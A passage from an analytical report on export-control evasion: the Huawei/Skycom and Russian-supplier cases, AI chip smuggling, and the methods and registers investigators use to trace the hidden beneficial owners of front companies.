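Hua Ying, a Huawei subsidiary, owned all of Skycom in February 2007. That November it transferred the shares to Canicula Holdings, which Huawei also controlled, according to a Justice Department statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. Huawei then told its banks that it had sold Skycom to an unrelated party. But Skycom's directors were Huawei employees, and Huawei made all of Skycom's important decisions, according to JD Supra. Meng Wanzhou, who later became Huawei's chief financial officer, was a Skycom director from February 2008 to April 2009. She accepted this account in her 2021 agreement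 with the U.S. Department of Justice, which then dropped the charges against her.

Reuters exposed the link in 2012 and 2013, partly through filings at the Hong Kong Companies Registry that showed the directorships of Meng and others with Huawei connections. One of Huawei's banks then wanted an explanation, and in August 2013 Meng gave one of its executives a presentation that misdescribed the relationship. One bank cleared more than $100 million of Skycom transactions through the United States between 2010 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Charged*.

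The US government charged Huawei in 2018 and put it on the Entity List in May 2019 with 68 affiliates. BIS added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 a year later, bringing the total to 152, each listed by name. In 2020 it also extended the foreign direct product rule, which cut Huawei off from TSMC.

The criminal case took much longer. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on 10 of 12 counts. These included bank fraud, violations of the Iran sanctions and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*. The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise. Huawei's lawyer said the company would appeal (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech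 giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The judge is due to sentence Huawei on 14 September 2027, almost twenty years after the supposed sale of Skycom.

Current ownership data alone would have misled a bank. After November 2007, Skycom's shareholder of record was Canicula, an unfamiliar company registered in Mauritius, which fitted Huawei's claim that it had sold Skycom. The history of the shares and the list of directors would have been more useful to a bank. A register of beneficial owners would have helped if Canicula had truthfully named Huawei, but Huawei was already lying to its banks about this and could have lied to a register too.

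### Russia's suppliers after 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and other allies restricted exports of goods that Russia's arms industry needs. They later agreed on a list of 50 "common high priority" types of goods, ranging from processors to bearings and machine tools. Russia needed far more of these than a single smuggler could supply. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) write in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the reality of evasion is "often more bland" than spy stories because of the need for scale.

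Russia's imports of the goods immediately fell to well under half their earlier average. They began to recover in late 2022, mainly through China. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in a later edition of the same tracker, put China's share at about 25 to 30 percent before the war and 75 to 85 percent now. Direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls have almost disappeared.

It is harder to say how complete the recovery was, because the KSE Institute, the Ukrainian research centre behind the tracker, has published two rather different accounts. Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month in the 14 months before the invasion and $932 million a month in 2023, according to KSE figures reported by bne IntelliNews. KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) accordingly described a decline of only 10 percent. The 2026 tracker shows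 that imports fell by more than half for an extended period and have not returned to their pre-war level.

Much of the gap probably comes from the data. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so the tracker adds up the exports to Russia that other countries report. Those countries have a reason to under-report that trade, and the United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail. The tracker acknowledges that it undercounts evasion. A fall of more than half is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the controls' effect in money terms.

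The money figures also hide a rise in prices. Between 2021 and 2024, prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers and 9 percent for others, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025). Suppose Russia spent 10 percent less and paid 87 percent more for everything. Its purchases would then be

0.90 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 48 percent of the earlier quantity.

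This is only an illustration, because not everything came from China and the two figures cover different years. But it shows how a buyer can spend nearly as much as before and get about half the goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of around 300 percent. They warn that such estimates depend heavily on the method. Russia was already paying a premium before the war, though a smaller one.

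Russia's supply of integrated circuits for guided weapons, the most sensitive group on the list, suffered more lasting damage. Russia had bought these mainly from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Hong Kong became its largest source, but sold it much less than the Dutch had. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified 55 Hong Kong companies that exported at least $55 million of sanctioned critical goods to Russia between 2024 and February 2025. The Hong Kong government says it enforces only UN sanctions, so these traders were not breaking local sanctions law. Investigators learned about such suppliers from customs records, journalists and Western components that Ukrainian authorities removed from Russian weapons.

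New measures also put pressure on the banks that traders relied on. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. Russia's monthly imports of one group of Indian electronics rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly sent India's banks a warning letter that July, and by September the trade had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the threat of sanctions. One episode can't prove that, but no addition to the Entity List has had an effect this large and this easy to see.

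In June 2024 BIS also added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List because so many shell companies had used them. A new company that registers at one of them therefore needs a licence from its first order. This is an easy way to counter re-registration. If BIS had listed the address of Beijing E-Science as well as its name, the restriction would also have covered Microblox, which the company's chairman set up there a week later. A smuggler can still rent another office, but that takes some extra effort.

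Ownership data would have picked out some of the Hong Kong traders. Citizens of Russia or other former Soviet states founded more than a fifth of the 55 companies, according to StateWatch. Such a founder is a reason to ask questions, though many Russians abroad run honest businesses. For up to four-fifths of the companies, the founders' nationality would have raised no suspicion.

### How the fronts came to light

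People who work on export controls often say that tips, seizures and documents expose more fronts than registers do. These cases mostly support them.

| Case | What exposed it | What the parties hid | Would ownership data have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruchhausen | Reported tips; customs work | Destination | Mainly in linking his companies |
| Mueller | Seizures in two ports | A listed buyer | Yes, unless he used a nominee |
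| Toshiba Machine | A letter from an insider | What the goods could do | No |
| Khan | Intelligence work; a seizure | Destination and use | Very little |
| Mayrow | Not disclosed | Destination | Mainly in linking the companies |
| ZTE | A leaked packing list | The company behind the deals | Unlikely |
| Skycom | Journalists, using leaks and a register | Continuing control | Yes, with past owners and directors |
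| Russia's suppliers | Trade data; parts in weapons | Destination | For some traders |

Skycom is the only case in which a public register clearly contributed to the discovery. The register was an ordinary company register, and the useful facts were about directors and past shareholders. The reporters already had documents about Skycom's offer to Iran, which gave them a reason to look it up. In several other cases, once investigators had a suspect's name, ownership information could have shown them what else the suspect owned.

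The comparison is weaker evidence against registers of beneficial owners than it appears. Hardly any existed before the late 2010s, so they had no chance to help expose Bruchhausen or Khan. Sales that companies refuse after checking the owner also don't become famous cases. Governments don't always disclose their methods either, so an agency could use a register to find a front company and later credit an unnamed source. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a review of American export controls, warned that secrecy limited its evidence about how some countries acquired technology.

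The claim fairly describes how people found fronts in the past, but it doesn't show that better registers would be useless. It does suggest spending money on sources of first leads, such as rewards for insiders and cargo inspections. Kumagai's letter was accurate and cost the authorities nothing, but Japanese officials wasted it by asking only the company he had accused.

Several of these responses also came late. Bruchhausen's scheme lasted more than ten years, and the American case against Huawei took eight years to go from charges to a verdict. A late conviction can still deter others, but the buyer may already have had nearly all the use it wanted from the chips, because an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear.

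### Where AI chips differ

AI servers are far more valuable than most of the goods in these cases. Earthmade's alleged first order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. The 55 Hong Kong traders each sold Russia an average of about $1 million of goods in a little over a year, less than the price of four such servers. Unlike a sale of microcontrollers, a server order as large as Earthmade's can cover the cost of visiting the customer.

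The high value also helps the smuggler. Earthmade's alleged exports were worth more than $300 million, over five times the recorded sales of all 55 Hong Kong traders combined. An organiser with that much money at stake can rent real offices, hire staff and wait a year before placing an order. Russia's suppliers survived because there were many of them, but a chip network may need only one or two convincing front companies.

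AI servers fall between Mayrow's parts and Toshiba's machines in size. Twelve thousand microcontrollers fit into a few boxes, while a large milling machine needs a ship to carry it and a crew to install it. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a cargo aircraft can easily carry a hundred of them, or about 13 tonnes. Customs officers could find such a shipment if they knew which one to open, but it is small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary electronics shipments. Loose chips are even easier to hide, although the buyer then has to build servers around them.

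AI chips and servers also come from a small group of firms, while microcontrollers have many makers and a great many distributors. If the AI suppliers shared what they knew about suspicious buyers, a front company rejected by one would have trouble buying from another. The market for resold servers is wider and harder to monitor. Having few suppliers also doesn't guarantee that they will be honest. Very few companies in the world could have made the milling machines that Toshiba Machine sold, and Toshiba Machine lied for its customer.

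AI servers are also easier to check after delivery than most of the goods in these cases. A microcontroller may be inside a washing machine or a bomb, and there are too many to inspect. Hundreds of AI servers need a building with a large electricity supply and heavy cooling. A buyer who claims to be running them in Malaysia should be able to show an inspector the room, the power bill and the serial numbers on the machines. Risinger and colleagues mention that smugglers have allegedly used dummy servers to disguise shipments of American chips to China, so the inspector has to check the serial numbers carefully.

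## How investigators trace a company's owners

An inspector can check whether servers are where the buyer said they would be, but finding out who is behind the buyer is mostly desk work. Investigators start with the name on an invoice, trace the owners through company filings, and then compare what they find with what the company has shipped, bought and borrowed.

### From an invoice to a list of owners

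The name on an invoice may be only a brand, and one group can have several companies with almost identical names in different countries. So an investigator begins by finding the company's registration number or its Legal Entity Identifier, a code that many companies need for financial dealings. The number proves that the company exists but not that it placed the order, because anyone can copy a real company's details onto a purchase order.

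With the number, the investigator can collect the company's filings, which usually give its directors, address, capital and stated business, and in many countries its shareholders. Old filings matter as much as current ones, as the Skycom case showed. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a database of the Swiss commercial register that preserves this history. It connects people to companies only through events in the company's record, such as resolutions, which an AI agent can then search in order. Filings are good evidence of what someone reported to the registry, but many registries don't check whether it is true.

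If a shareholder is another company, the investigator looks up that company's shareholders too, and continues until each chain ends in a person, a government or a body whose owners are not public. The search may stop early for Chinese shareholders because foreign users have lost access to parts of China's company databases. Large searches also need a cutoff for small holdings. Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, followed holdings of at least about 10 percent at each level. This saves a lot of work, but it would miss someone who owns 54 percent of the buyer through six wholly owned companies that each hold 9 percent.

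When an ownership chain crosses borders, the names in it are often recorded in different scripts. A family name spelled Zhang in mainland Chinese documents is often spelled Cheung in Hong Kong ones, while two people called Zhang Wei may write their names with different characters. Automatically converting names into Latin letters is of limited help. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested five conversion schemes on names in Indian scripts, and they reproduced the recorded Latin spelling exactly for between 0.8 and 4.5 percent of names. These figures may not apply to Chinese, which has a standard romanisation, but investigators should still search for the original characters as well as the Latin spelling.

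The opposite mistake is to treat two people as one. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men with the same name on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The matching program behind OpenSanctions, a public database of sanctions lists, scored them 0.98 out of 1 as a match, even though their identity numbers and fathers' names differ. Dates of birth and identity numbers are therefore much better evidence than names, though many registries withhold them.

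When shareholder records don't reveal who owns a company, investigators look for other companies with the same address, officers or phone number. Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla (2023), in *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement*, grouped Mexican shell companies through shared owners and managers and compared the groups with public contracts. This let them treat apparently separate suppliers as one group. They knew which companies to look at because they studied two corruption cases that others had already documented, whereas a chip investigator usually has to identify the companies first.

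A shared detail, such as an address, is weaker evidence of a connection between companies when more companies share it. In the leaked offshore records analysed in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (Bingham, 2026), a single address can link about 37,000 people and companies. Two companies at that address may have nothing in common except the agent who registered them. A shared personal phone number is much stronger evidence, although it too may belong to an accountant with many clients.

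### Comparing the company with its trade and money

Customs records can connect a company to particular goods. They typically list the shipper, recipient, description and value, though many governments don't release records of individual shipments. The research group AEOW/INPACT (2025) used export data to identify six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. In one case, a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam Technologies, sent 8 A100s and then 16 more to a company in Hong Kong. An electronics trade association linked the Vietnamese company to the website of a Chinese one, Etron Global.

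The export data is evidence that someone declared those shipments, but declarations can be vague or misleading. A search for "H100" will miss a server that the shipper described as computer parts, and the recipient may be a freight company that never owned the goods. A shared website suggests that the two companies are related, but the investigator would still want to find a common shareholder or director.

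Investigators can use public tenders to trace the trade from the buyer's end, because tenders name buyers inside China and sometimes the exact chip. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply buyers on the Entity List, though the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. A tender shows what a buyer asked for, and an award shows who agreed to supply it, but only a delivery record or an inspection can confirm that the chips arrived.

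A company's accounts can show that it could not have paid for its own order, as they might have done with Hao Global. But small companies in many countries file only a brief balance sheet, and the accounts for the year of the purchase may be published after the servers have been moved elsewhere.

Financing documents can help identify who paid. Lenders often register their claims over a borrower's equipment, and a loan agreement may name a guarantor. If a Chinese company guarantees the debts of a small Malaysian cloud company, the two clearly have some relationship, but it may be an ordinary commercial one. A customer that needs the computing power has its own reason to help the supplier borrow.

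### The arithmetic of indirect ownership

Once the shareholdings are known, an investigator can calculate how much of the buyer each owner holds through all the chains together. This is called integrated ownership. Let W be a matrix, or grid of numbers, in which the entry in row i and column j is the fraction of company j that i owns directly. Multiplying W by itself gives the holdings through every chain of two links, W³ gives those through three links, and so on. Integrated ownership, S, is the sum:

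S = W + W² + W³ + …

Multiplying S by W gives the same series without its first term, so SW = S − W. Rearranging this gives

S = W(I − W)⁻¹ = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A computer can therefore add up infinitely many chains with one matrix inversion.

Suppose A owns 48 percent of B. B owns 50 percent of C and 20 percent of D, while C owns 60 percent of D and also 40 percent of B. B and C thus own parts of each other, which is called a cross-holding. Outsiders own the remaining shares. If b, c and d are A's integrated shares in the other three companies, then

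b = 0.48 + 0.40c

c = 0.50b

d = 0.20b + 0.60c

Substituting the second equation into the first gives b = 0.48 + 0.20b, so b = 0.60. It follows that c = 0.30 and d = 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. A holds no shares in D directly but has a 30 percent interest in it. Inverting the whole matrix gives every company's position:

| Owner | Share of B: direct, integrated | Share of C: direct, integrated | Share of D: direct, integrated |
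|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48%, 60% | 0%, 30% | 0%, 30% |
| B | 0%, 25% | 50%, 62.5% | 20%, 62.5% |
| C | 40%, 50% | 0%, 25% | 60%, 85% |

A's share of B rises from 48 to 60 percent because B partly owns itself through C. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020), which applies the method to Italian companies, explains integrated ownership as a flow of dividends. If B pays out a dollar, A gets 48 cents and C gets 40. C passes half of its 40 cents back to B, which pays out those 20 cents in the same proportions. As the cycle repeats, A's total approaches 60 cents.

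An investigator can't add together the integrated shares of D in the table, because A's interest in D is also counted in B's and C's. The total would be far more than 100 percent. *The network of global corporate control* (2011) warns that measuring control with the same kind of sum severely overestimates the power of companies in a loop and of the shareholders above them.

The calculation can also fail completely. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) notes that the sum has a finite answer if a quantity called the Frobenius root of W is below one. The paper says this is always true of ownership networks, and it is as long as no group of companies entirely owns itself. Real companies have outside owners, but a data set may leave them out. When *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) applied the method to British company data, the full sum diverged, and the calculation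 worked only after a factor of 0.999 slightly reduced the weight of longer chains.

### Owning without controlling

Integrated ownership measures who gets the profits, which may be quite different from who makes the decisions. Suppose X owns 49 percent of a chip buyer, and a holding company owns the other 51 percent. X also owns 49 percent of the holding company, and Y owns the remaining 51 percent of it. Their integrated shares in the buyer are

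X: 0.49 + (0.49 × 0.51) ≈ 74 percent

Y: 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 26 percent

X would receive almost three-quarters of the profits but lose every ordinary vote. Y controls the holding company and, through it, the buyer. If Y were a Chinese cloud group, an investigator who only multiplied the ownership percentages would mistake it for a minority investor.

It is harder to say who has control when nobody has a majority. One common measure is the Shapley–Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised for voting bodies. It imagines the shareholders joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the pivotal shareholder is the one whose votes bring the coalition past the number needed to win. For n shareholders,

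voting power of i = (orders in which i is pivotal) ÷ n!

where n! is the total number of possible orders. If three shareholders have 40, 30 and 30 percent, any two of them can win. The second to join is always pivotal, so each has a power of one-third, despite the largest holder's extra shares.

A large stake can also give its holder no control. *De Facto Control* (2017) analyzes voting power in a dispute over whether several Philippine companies were really foreign. In one ownership structure, Canadian investors held 33.31 percent of the equity. They had no effective control if decisions needed a simple majority, but would have had joint control if decisions needed two-thirds of the votes. An investigator therefore needs the company's articles of association, which set the voting rules, as well as its share register.

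Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, extend the index to chains of companies. In their example, a company has three shareholders: P with 40 percent, Q with 30 percent, and a holding company with 30 percent. Q and an outsider each own half of the holding company, so each has an even chance of controlling it. If Q does, Q commands 60 percent of the votes in the company below and is certain to win. If the outsider does, Q is one of three equally powerful shareholders. Q's power is therefore

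(1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

although its integrated ownership is 45 percent. P, the largest direct shareholder, has a power of only one-sixth.

Mizuno and colleagues applied this measure to 49 million companies and found that governments had more potential control than conventional methods had suggested. This could matter for a chip buyer in which several Chinese state funds hold small stakes. But the index treats every order in which shareholders could join a coalition as equally likely, even though two funds owned by the same government may always vote together. It also measures only what a shareholder could do, so an investigator still needs meeting minutes, emails or witnesses to learn who actually runs the company.

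### How well software finds hidden owners

Software is already very good at deciding whether two records describe the same person or company. Smith and colleagues collected 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources and used analysts' judgments to determine which pairs matched. In their test, a rule-based program found 99.4 percent of the true matches, but about 15 percent of the matches it reported were wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, found 99.1 percent, and only about 1 percent of its reported matches were wrong.

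The gap between the two programs is real, but the high scores partly reflect an easy test. Most of the pairs were true matches, so a program that answered "same" every time would have scored 87 percent. The test also included only pairs that an earlier search had found similar in some way. Only 0.4 percent of the records had their main name in Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the programs match Chinese names.

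Finding all of a company's names in a large database is much harder. In *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains*, Qi, Li and Guo (2026) tested this on 3,633 company names from ten places, including China and Hong Kong. A better search method raised the share of pairs of names belonging to the same company that were found from 54 to 77 percent. But the share correctly grouped rose only from 32.5 to 33.3 percent, because the program that made the final decision rejected nearly all the new pairs. Qi, Li and Guo deliberately left that program unchanged, so retraining it might help. They also gave it only names and countries, while an investigator can use addresses and registration numbers.

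Companies in the same group pose a different problem because they are separate legal entities and may have unrelated names. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) cites research finding that the main difficulty in linking such companies is choosing which pairs to compare.

Matching records cannot find an owner who left no trace in them. Bingham tested whether software could recover hidden owners from the Panama Papers and other offshore leaks. Bingham removed the leaks' 84,172 known links between beneficial owners and their companies, then measured how often a program ranked the true owner above a wrong candidate with a similar number of other connections. Guessing would score 0.5.

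The score was exactly 0.5 for owners with no other connections, who made up about a fifth of the total. Once the ownership link is gone, such an owner looks the same as every other unconnected person in the network, so any program that uses only the pattern of connections must rate them all equally. The score was 0.56 for owners with one connection and 0.96 for the very few with more than 40.

Other data rarely helped. Among the unconnected owners, 94.6 percent had a name that appeared nowhere else in the leaks, and only 0.04 percent of owners' names matched a US sanctions list of about 20,000 names. Bingham also shows that a badly designed test can easily make software look successful. If the wrong candidates are all people with a visible link to the company, a program can score 0.989 by choosing the one person without a link, whereas the score on a fair test was 0.577.

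These results weaken the popular argument that investigators already have the corporate and trade records they need and only have to combine them. Power makes this argument in *Stopping Sensitive Technology Flows*, written for Sayari, which sells software for combining such records. Combining records should help with a chip network whose companies keep shipping goods and sharing directors, but it will help much less with an owner whose name appears only in one private agreement. Bingham recommends investigating the agents who set up the companies, since the busiest 1 percent of intermediaries handled 62.7 percent of the recorded incorporations.

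Other researchers have tried to predict which companies are suspicious from their ownership structure. Jofre and colleagues scored about three million companies in nine European countries on ownership chains unusually long for the company's size and industry, links to countries on official blacklists or grey lists, and the use of trusts or similar bodies that hide the owners. A simple statistical model correctly identified 83 percent of sanctioned companies and 87 percent of the others.

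Those figures would produce an enormous number of false alarms in practice. Only 117 of the 3,064,089 companies were under sanctions, so the researchers tested the model on a sample in which half the entries were sanctioned companies. Applied to the full set, the same rates would give

0.833 × 117 ≈ 97 sanctioned companies flagged

0.128 × 3,063,972 ≈ 392,000 other companies flagged

Only about one flagged company in 4,000 would be under sanctions. Some of the others may be guilty of undiscovered wrongdoing, but an investigator couldn't check them all. The 83 percent figure may also be too high, because the researchers drew repeatedly from the 117 companies to make 1,170 entries before dividing the sample. The same company could therefore appear in both the training data and the test data. *Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024), a later version covering 2.6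 million companies, again reports strong predictions.

A lack of confirmed cases limits most of this research. Tiwari, Gepp and Kumar, in *Using data analytics to distinguish legitimate and illegitimate shell companies*, report accuracy between 88 and 98 percent. According to Bond University's *New algorithm hunts down money launderers*, Tiwari tuned the method on 200 suspect companies from an anti-corruption group's list. Someone had already noticed those companies, so the method may be worse at finding better-hidden ones. For chip smuggling, investigators have only a handful of court cases to learn from. Two of the front companies in those cases, Janford and Hao Global, also seem to have had short, simple ownership chains, which count as a sign of low risk in the European model.

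### C4ADS's count of restricted chips

C4ADS, the research organisation that studied Megaspeed's ownership, has combined several of these methods to look for restricted chips. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips and send similar hardware onward.

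In September 2026, C4ADS reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million (about $30,000 each), between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often part of much larger contracts, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the deals.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives four examples. In the clearest, an institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four A100 chips. Corporate records showed that the supplier was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and C4ADS found that the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. These findings identify the supplier's parent but not where the supplier got the chips.

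The other examples are weaker evidence of chip purchases. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but nobody had yet won the contract. The remaining two contracts were awarded, one for networking and server equipment and one for a facial recognition server, but their published descriptions don't name a restricted AI chip. Even a completed purchase might not involve recent smuggling, because a reseller could have old stock. The A100 became restricted in October 2022, and Nvidia sold the A800 in China until late 2023.

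C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly less than the price of one server in Earthmade's alleged first order. If all the shipments were eight-chip servers at Earthmade's price, they contained about 380 chips. Those chips and the university purchases together make up less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025.

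C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents. Public contracts also leave out private buyers, including most of the large AI companies that need the most chips. Customs searches miss misdescribed goods and countries whose shipment records are unavailable. The counts are useful as evidence of particular routes and buyers, but they can't show whether smuggling is rising or falling, because a smaller count next year could mean either that there was less smuggling or that universities had stopped naming the chips in their contracts.

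### The name at the end of the chain

Suppose the investigator has the right company, the filings are current, the names match, and the chain leads to one Malaysian citizen who holds all the shares. The matrix assigns her 100 percent of the company and the voting index assigns her all the voting power.

If she is a nominee for a businessman in Shenzhen, the calculations are correct for the filings and wrong about the owner.

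To find out whether a company's registered owner is standing in for someone else, investigators need to know who paid for the shares, who receives the profits and whose instructions the directors follow. The registered owner's tax records or earlier career might show that she could not have afforded the company, which would justify a closer look. Proof is more likely to come from bank records or a private agreement. Police can get a court order for those, but a chip seller has to ask the customer for them.

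## Registers of beneficial owners

Many countries now require companies to tell the government who their beneficial owners are, so that police and banks don't have to trace the ownership chain from scratch. If a chip buyer's only shareholder is a nominee, the register should name the person she holds the shares for. The register helps a chip seller only if the company told the truth and the seller is allowed to see the entry.

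### How a register works

A company asks its shareholders whether they hold their shares for themselves, records the names of the beneficial owners and files them with the registrar. The usual threshold is 25 percent of the shares or votes, and anyone who controls the company in another way also counts as a beneficial owner. If four people own a quarter each, a register for holdings of "25 percent or more" includes all of them, but a register for "more than 25 percent" includes only those who control the company in another way.

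Malaysia's rules are stricter than most. The *Guidelines for the Reporting Framework for Beneficial Ownership of Companies*, issued by the company registrar, SSM, set the threshold at 20 percent. They also cover anyone whose recommendations most of the directors always follow, even if that person has no shares and no job at the company. A businessman in Shenzhen who gives orders to a Malaysian nominee is therefore a beneficial owner and must tell the company so. If a company can't find its beneficial owner, it names a senior manager and gives the reason. A company owned by a foreign state names the government office responsible, which would be more useful to an investigator than a manager's name.

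A registrar can fairly easily confirm that a listed owner exists and has agreed to be named, but it is much harder to confirm that she owns the shares for herself. Most registrars leave that second check to the company or to the agent who set it up. In Malaysia the company itself must verify its owners, using documents such as certified passports, so a dishonest company is responsible for verifying its own false entry.

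FATF sets the international standard in its Recommendation 24, which it toughened in March 2022. Governments must now ensure that their authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who owns companies. Countries could previously rely on a single source, such as the companies themselves or their banks, but must now combine several, according to *Revision to Recommendation 24, Part II* (2024), a note from FATF's Caribbean affiliate, CFATF.

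One of those sources must be a public body that keeps a register, or an alternative that gives the authorities equally efficient access. The standard also covers foreign companies with sufficient links to a country, and it requires nominees to disclose whom they act for. It does not require governments to open their registers to the public. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) includes sanctions evaders among the people the revision should stop, but the standard was written for financial crime, with police and banks in mind rather than exporters.

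### The law in six places

The table gives the main rules in late 2026 for six places that chips, or the money for them, may pass through.

| Place | Where the information is kept | Ownership threshold | Who may look | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Central register | More than 25% | Public agencies | Fine of up to S$25,000 per offence |
| Malaysia | Central register | 20% or more | Authorities, banks and similar firms, and anyone the owner authorises | Up to 10 years in prison, a RM3 million fine, or both |
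| Hong Kong | Each company's own register | More than 25% | Law enforcement officers | Up to two years in prison and a HK$300,000 fine |
| United Arab Emirates | Each company's own register and its licensing authority | 25% or more | Authorities | Administrative fines |
| China | Central database run by the central bank | 25% or more | State bodies, and banks checking customers | Fine of up to 50,000 yuan |
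| United States | Treasury database, for foreign companies only | 25% or more | Government agencies, and banks with the customer's consent | Up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

None of the six registers is open to the public. Hong Kong's is the hardest to search because each company keeps its own register, and an officer has to ask to see it. Legalmondo's *Ultimate Beneficial Owners in Hong Kong* says officers may inspect a register to prevent, detect or investigate money laundering or terrorist financing. Selling American chips to the mainland is not in itself either of these, so an officer would also need to suspect a financial crime.

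The United Arab Emirates has dozens of company registrars, because each emirate and many free zones have their own, and an investigator has to know which one to ask. China started its database of beneficial owners in November 2024 and gave existing companies a year to file. Small companies owned only by individuals can avoid filing if they promise that nobody else controls them or takes their profits. The database might show who owns a company in Shenzhen, but an American investigator would need China's cooperation to use it. It also doesn't cover a company that the same owner sets up in Malaysia.

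### Singapore's register and its nominees

Singapore has had a central register of beneficial owners since July 2020. A new company must report its beneficial owners on the day it registers. In June 2025 the government added central registers of nominee directors and nominee shareholders, and existing companies had until the end of that year to file.

Singapore's company registrar, ACRA, defines a nominee director as one who is accustomed or obliged to follow someone else's wishes, in its *Registers of Nominee Directors Guidance for Companies* (2025). This generally includes the local resident whom a foreign owner hires to meet Singapore's residency rule. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Amendments to Enhance Transparency of Beneficial Ownership of Companies and LLPs*, anyone can now buy a company's business profile and see that a director or shareholder is a nominee, but only public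 agencies can see whom the nominee represents. A seller who bought the profile would know to ask who that is, which matters more for a nominee shareholder than for a director hired to meet the residency rule.

FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), for which assessors visited in July 2025, provides the best evidence on how a closed register performs. About 91 percent of companies and limited liability partnerships had filed, but the registrar, ACRA, had audited less than 1 percent of them and did not aim its audits at riskier businesses. It relied on the agents who form companies to identify owners properly, but did not inspect 45 percent of those agents during the review period. The assessors concluded that the information was "largely unverified" and rated Singapore only partially compliant with Recommendation 24.

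Some entries don't name a person. As of December 2024, 4,165 companies, about 1 percent of the register, had listed only foreign corporations as their owners. An investigator who finds such an entry has to continue the search in another country. Foreign companies that merely hold a bank account or property in Singapore don't have to register. A company from the British Virgin Islands could therefore pay for servers from a Singapore account, and only the bank would have a record of its owner.

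Singapore's investigators usually ask banks and other regulated firms about owners instead of using the register. They may do this because a bank can also supply payment records. But investigators have the best access to the register, so their preference for another source is a poor sign for it.

Penalties for false entries have been small. Between 2021 and 2024 ACRA cancelled the registrations of six agents who had knowingly filed false information. Courts convicted and fined five individuals. The largest fine was S$27,000 (about $20,000), or about 7 percent of the price of one server in Earthmade's alleged first order.

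In July 2026 a minister defended the government's system in Parliament (Pillai 2026, *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai*). He said that companies must verify their owners periodically, that agents check them too, and that ACRA carries out "risk-based audits". His description of the audits is hard to reconcile with FATF's finding about them. His claim that Singapore did well overall is better supported, and he promised to study the recommendations. FATF could not judge the nominee registers because they were only weeks old when the assessors visited.

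FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rates Malaysia largely compliant with Recommendation 24, a higher rating than Singapore's, but only moderately effective on ownership transparency, the same as Singapore. The full evaluation, which Bernama's *Malaysia Has Comprehensive Legal Framework On Proliferation Financing* (2025) quotes, found that banks and similar firms had trouble identifying beneficial owners and getting accurate data on them, and concluded that this weakened Malaysia's ability to detect sanctions evasion.

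### The American register

The United States created a register that would have been one of the world's largest, then exempted nearly every company from it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. Three years later, a rule took effect that required about 32 million companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Opponents challenged the law in court and won several temporary injunctions.

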